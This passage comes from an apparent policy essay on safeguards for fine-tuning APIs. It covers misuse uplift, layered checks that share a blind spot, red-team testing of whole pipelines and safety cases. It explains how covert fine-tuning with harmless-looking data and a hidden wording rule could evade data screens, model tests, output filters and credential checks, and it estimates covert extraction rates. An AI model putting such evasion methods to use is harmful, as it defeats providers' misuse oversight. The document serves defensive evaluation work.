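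There is some evidence that people do go elsewhere. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, and that the wider effort also used locally run AI models.

A propaganda campaign doesn't need the best available model, however. For harder tasks, the risk that a fine-tuning API adds depends on how much more its models can do than the alternatives. Brown and colleagues call the added help from a stronger model misuse uplift and calculate it as a difference between success rates. Applied to fine-tuning, it is

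Δ = r_API − r_open,

where r_API is the share of dangerous tasks that somebody could complete with a covertly tuned hosted model, and r_open the share that the same person could complete with the best open model they can tune and run. If the rates are 60% and 50%, closing the API to that person prevents success on 10% of the tasks. If they are equal, it prevents nothing, although it may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to use the open model.

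The result depends heavily on which open model is used as the baseline. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that did little better than guessing on their dangerous biology questions. It improved by nearly 50 percentage points with indirect help from stronger models that refused the questions when asked directly. But they had selected questions on which three strong models agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. Two of those three were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, whose weights anyone can download. By that standard, a person able to run either one would have gained nothing on these questions from the models that refused.

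Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. OpenAI gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on security challenges in a coding environment. The tuned model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. It may have been marginally more capable at biology than other open models.

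This open model was therefore still behind o3, even after serious effort to close the gap. But o3 was below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk in either field, so the gap matters less than one between a harmless model and a dangerous one. The result is also more than a year old. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and there are newer open models such as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. The 2025 comparison can't show whether the gap on these tasks has grown or shrunk since then. A general ranking of models can't show this either, because a model can be far behind overall and still know enough about one pathogen to be dangerous.

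Before offering a model for fine-tuning, a provider would need to repeat OpenAI's experiment, comparing that model with the best open models available at the time. An old, small model that an insurer uses to draft letters may well be no more capable than the open ones, in which case strict identity checks would mostly inconvenience the insurer. If a new model can do dangerous work that no open model can, the restrictions are meant to stop people who have no other model to use for that work.

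## How much several layers add

A provider that lets customers tune a model with such abilities will want a layered defence, meaning several safeguards at different stages, so that each can catch what the others miss. How much a new layer adds depends mostly on whether it catches jobs that the earlier layers missed.

### Three checks with and without a shared blind spot

Suppose a provider runs three checks on every fine-tuning job, and each check alone misses 40% of harmful jobs (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, a harmful job that gets past one check is no more likely than any other harmful job to get past the next. The share of harmful jobs that pass all three is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

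Now suppose that 30% of harmful jobs are of a kind that none of the checks can detect. Each check still misses 40% overall, so it misses a share q of the other jobs, where

0.3 + 0.7q = 0.4.

This makes q one in seven. If the misses among those other jobs are independent, the share of harmful jobs that passes all three checks is

0.3 + 0.7 · (1/7)³ ≈ 30.2%.

| Number of checks | Harmful jobs that pass, independent misses | Harmful jobs that pass, shared blind spot |
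|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 30.0% |

A provider that tests each check separately can't tell which column applies to it, because a single check misses 40% of jobs in both. It has to run the second check on the jobs that the first one missed and count how many it catches. With the shared blind spot, the second check misses 79% of those jobs, and the third misses 96% of the jobs that got past the first two.

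The 30% also depends on which jobs attackers submit. Once they learn which kind gets through, they will submit more of that kind. If nine in ten harmful jobs are of that kind, about 90% will pass, even though the provider's checks haven't changed.

False alarms also accumulate. If each of three checks independently flags 1% of harmless jobs, together they flag 1 − 0.99³ of them, or about 3%. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, three checks would wrongly flag about 300 customers, compared with about 100 for one check. They would catch 9 of the 10 harmful jobs instead of 6 if their misses were independent, but only 7 with the shared blind spot. In that case, the provider would investigate about 200 more harmless jobs to catch one more harmful one.

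The provider could instead act only when at least two checks flag a job. If false alarms were independent, this would wrongly flag about 3 harmless jobs in 10,000, and it would still catch 66% of the harmful jobs despite the blind spot. But false alarms can overlap as well. An insurer's letters about fires and injuries might trigger both the data screen and the filters applied during use for the same reason. If the same 1% of harmless jobs trigger all three checks, requiring two flags would still wrongly flag all of them.

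### Which layers use the same evidence

Three of the usual layers rely on visible text: the screen of the training data, the test of the tuned model's answers, and the filters on prompts and replies. A covert file with harmless samples and routine-looking answers can therefore pass all three. A second moderation model from another company would correct some of the first one's mistakes on openly harmful text, but the covert file could also pass this model for the same reason.

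| Layer | What it examines | Could it reveal a hidden wording rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen of training samples | Text of each sample | No, if every sample is harmless |
| Test of the tuned model | Text of each answer | No, if the answers look routine |
| Filters on prompts and replies | Text of each exchange | Only if the prompts are openly harmful |
| Dataset-level detection | Links across many samples | Possibly, but untested |
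| Comparison of activations or weights | What training changed inside the model | Possibly, but untested |
| Account monitoring | Volume, subjects and links between accounts | Only indirectly |
| Identity and purpose checks | Documents and the customer's stated use | No, but they limit who can try |

Resistant training isn't in the table because it doesn't detect anything. It has a similar weakness, though, since it mostly protects refusals, which a covert fine-tuner can leave intact.

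The harmful fine-tuning jobs in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* had all passed OpenAI's own checks, so the audit's 56% detection rate measures what it adds after them. A provider needs a figure like this for each layer. An audit draws on several kinds of evidence, but giving one auditor more tools is not the same as adding layers. The auditor's scores had an AUC of 0.85 with access to the training data alone and 0.81 with all the tools.

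Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for using evidence beyond the text of a request, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. In the proposed system, a classifier assigns each model output to a risk category, such as advanced virology. The system releases the output only if the user's verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute, meet that category's requirements.

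A hidden wording rule would defeat this system, because the classifier would not put a routine-looking reply in a dangerous category, and so the provider would not ask for credentials. Credentials are independent evidence, but the provider checks them only when the visible text appears to fall in a dangerous category. A provider can avoid this by checking credentials before it accepts the training job.

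Human review often depends on a classifier in the same way. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests scanning for misuse with cheap automated methods and then having people confirm the results. This saves work and protects privacy, but reviewers see only what the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 60% of harmful accounts and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the provider catches 54% of harmful accounts. Human review adds a further layer only if the provider also shows reviewers some unflagged accounts, such as a random sample of those using its most capable models.

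### Testing the pipeline as a whole

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all of this is sufficient. The institute distinguishes safeguards that restrict what a user can get from the system, safeguards that deny people access, and maintenance that keeps both effective. It also recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence.

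The institute accepts evidence from tests of single components and from tests of all the safeguards together. For a fine-tuning API, component tests can help find weak layers, but the three-check example shows why they can't establish how many harmful jobs get through.

NIST advises giving the red team, the people who play the attackers, at least as much information about the system as a real attacker would have. If the team has less time or expertise than real attackers, the developer can compensate by making its task easier. NIST also suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability for the team.

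This guidance is voluntary and still a draft. NIST published the second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version, and neither does a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). The draft mentions fine-tuning APIs only briefly. NIST advises developers to consider when to allow such access at all, since it can weaken a model's safeguards.

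For a fine-tuning service, the red team's task should run from opening an account to obtaining prohibited answers. Getting a file past the data screen would not count as success if the tuned model failed its test or the provider closed the account before the team learned anything. The team should be able to see rejection messages and try again, as a real adversary would. To keep the exercise safe, the provider could declare a harmless subject off limits and set its filters to block it. NIST warns that such a stand-in must be at least as easy for the red team as the real task, or the exercise will make the safeguards look better than they are.

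In normal operation, a pipeline stops at the first rejection, so the later layers never examine the rejected jobs. In a test, the provider should run every check on every job, even after a rejection. Otherwise it can't see which checks miss the same jobs, or whether an expensive layer catches anything that a cheap one doesn't.

The test also needs enough different attacks. Suppose one of eight harmful jobs gets past all three checks in the earlier example. That result has a 32% chance if the misses are independent and a 20% chance if the checks share the blind spot, so it is weak evidence for either. With 50 jobs, the provider should expect about 3 to pass if the misses are independent and 15 if the blind spot is shared. Fifty slight variations on one attack wouldn't work, because they would probably all pass or fail together.

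The provider should run the harmless jobs through the same layers, including the filters applied after deployment, and should include many difficult jobs from content moderators, security firms and biology laboratories. With 1,000 harmless jobs, it could estimate a combined false positive rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. It should publish that rate alongside the detection rate for the whole pipeline, because a pipeline can stop every attack by rejecting so many jobs that half of the harmless ones are rejected too.

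No public test appears to cover a complete fine-tuning pipeline. Davies and colleagues' experiment included OpenAI's data screen and two monitors that ran during use, but no fine-tuning audit, account history or purpose check. The auditing experiment covered the data and the tuned model, but its researchers left monitoring during use to future work. Multiplying the miss rates from separate studies doesn't show how well a complete pipeline would work, because the studies used different attacks and none recorded which jobs the other safeguards would have missed. Providers may have run fuller tests privately.

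### A safety case for a fine-tuning service

Even after a good test, the provider still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore safety cases and ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of safeguards.

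*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the provider argues that the model can't do the dangerous task. If that remains true even after someone fine-tunes the model for the task as well as they can, the provider doesn't need to detect covert fine-tuning for that purpose. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is an example of the evidence an inability case needs. In the second form, which applies to more capable models, the provider has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

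*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument of the second form for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant has refusal training, identity checks, filters and account bans. A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results.

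The developer then estimates the risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) the probability of success after time t. The developer compares R with the assistant in service to R without it. Safeguards lower the risk by making people spend longer to reach the same chance of success. If somebody needs 100 answers and would use 5 a day, an unprotected model supplies them in 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, that person needs 60, and some will give up first.

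Covert fine-tuning would change this calculation because most of the customer's effort goes into trying to get a tuned model past the checks, before it gives its first answer. After that, short answers take few exchanges, while long instructions take thousands. A limit on the number of exchanges could therefore provide much of the support for a safety case about long instructions, but almost none for one about short answers.

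One step in the published argument fails for a fine-tuning API. Clymer and colleagues need the model to behave in tests as it will in use, and they dismiss tampering with the training data as implausible, arguing that nobody able to do it would want to help a novice cause harm. But a covert fine-tuner supplies the training data and wants the harmful help. The provider would have to replace that step with evidence from audits and tests on covert files. The argument would also have to cover the whole process of accepting and checking jobs, since every job produces a new, untested model.

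The people in the example are novices with less than $30,000, and each attempt takes them more than two weeks. A team able to design a hidden rule might be more skilled and better funded. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm.

Their developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards appears suddenly, and risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough. The one-month deadline is arbitrary and starts when the developer notices the problem. The developer watches the internet and black markets for new methods, but a covert fine-tuner can keep a working model private. A customer sending 200 exchanges a day, at 2 bits each, could extract a 1,000-word answer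 in 15 days. Even if the provider noticed on the first day, a one-month deadline would not yet have passed.

The provider can at least suspend a single tuned model at once without interrupting anyone else's service. NIST recommends practice drills for urgent cases of misuse, which would shorten the delay between an alarm and a suspension. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency also plans to update its general incident-response guidance and is considering adding a section on misuse. Participants at its workshop warned that automated attacks may move faster than people can react.

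Drills don't help with the time before the first alarm. A provider can measure this in the red-team test by counting how many prohibited answers the team obtains before anyone suspends its model. The provider can then set a limit on that number in the safety case.
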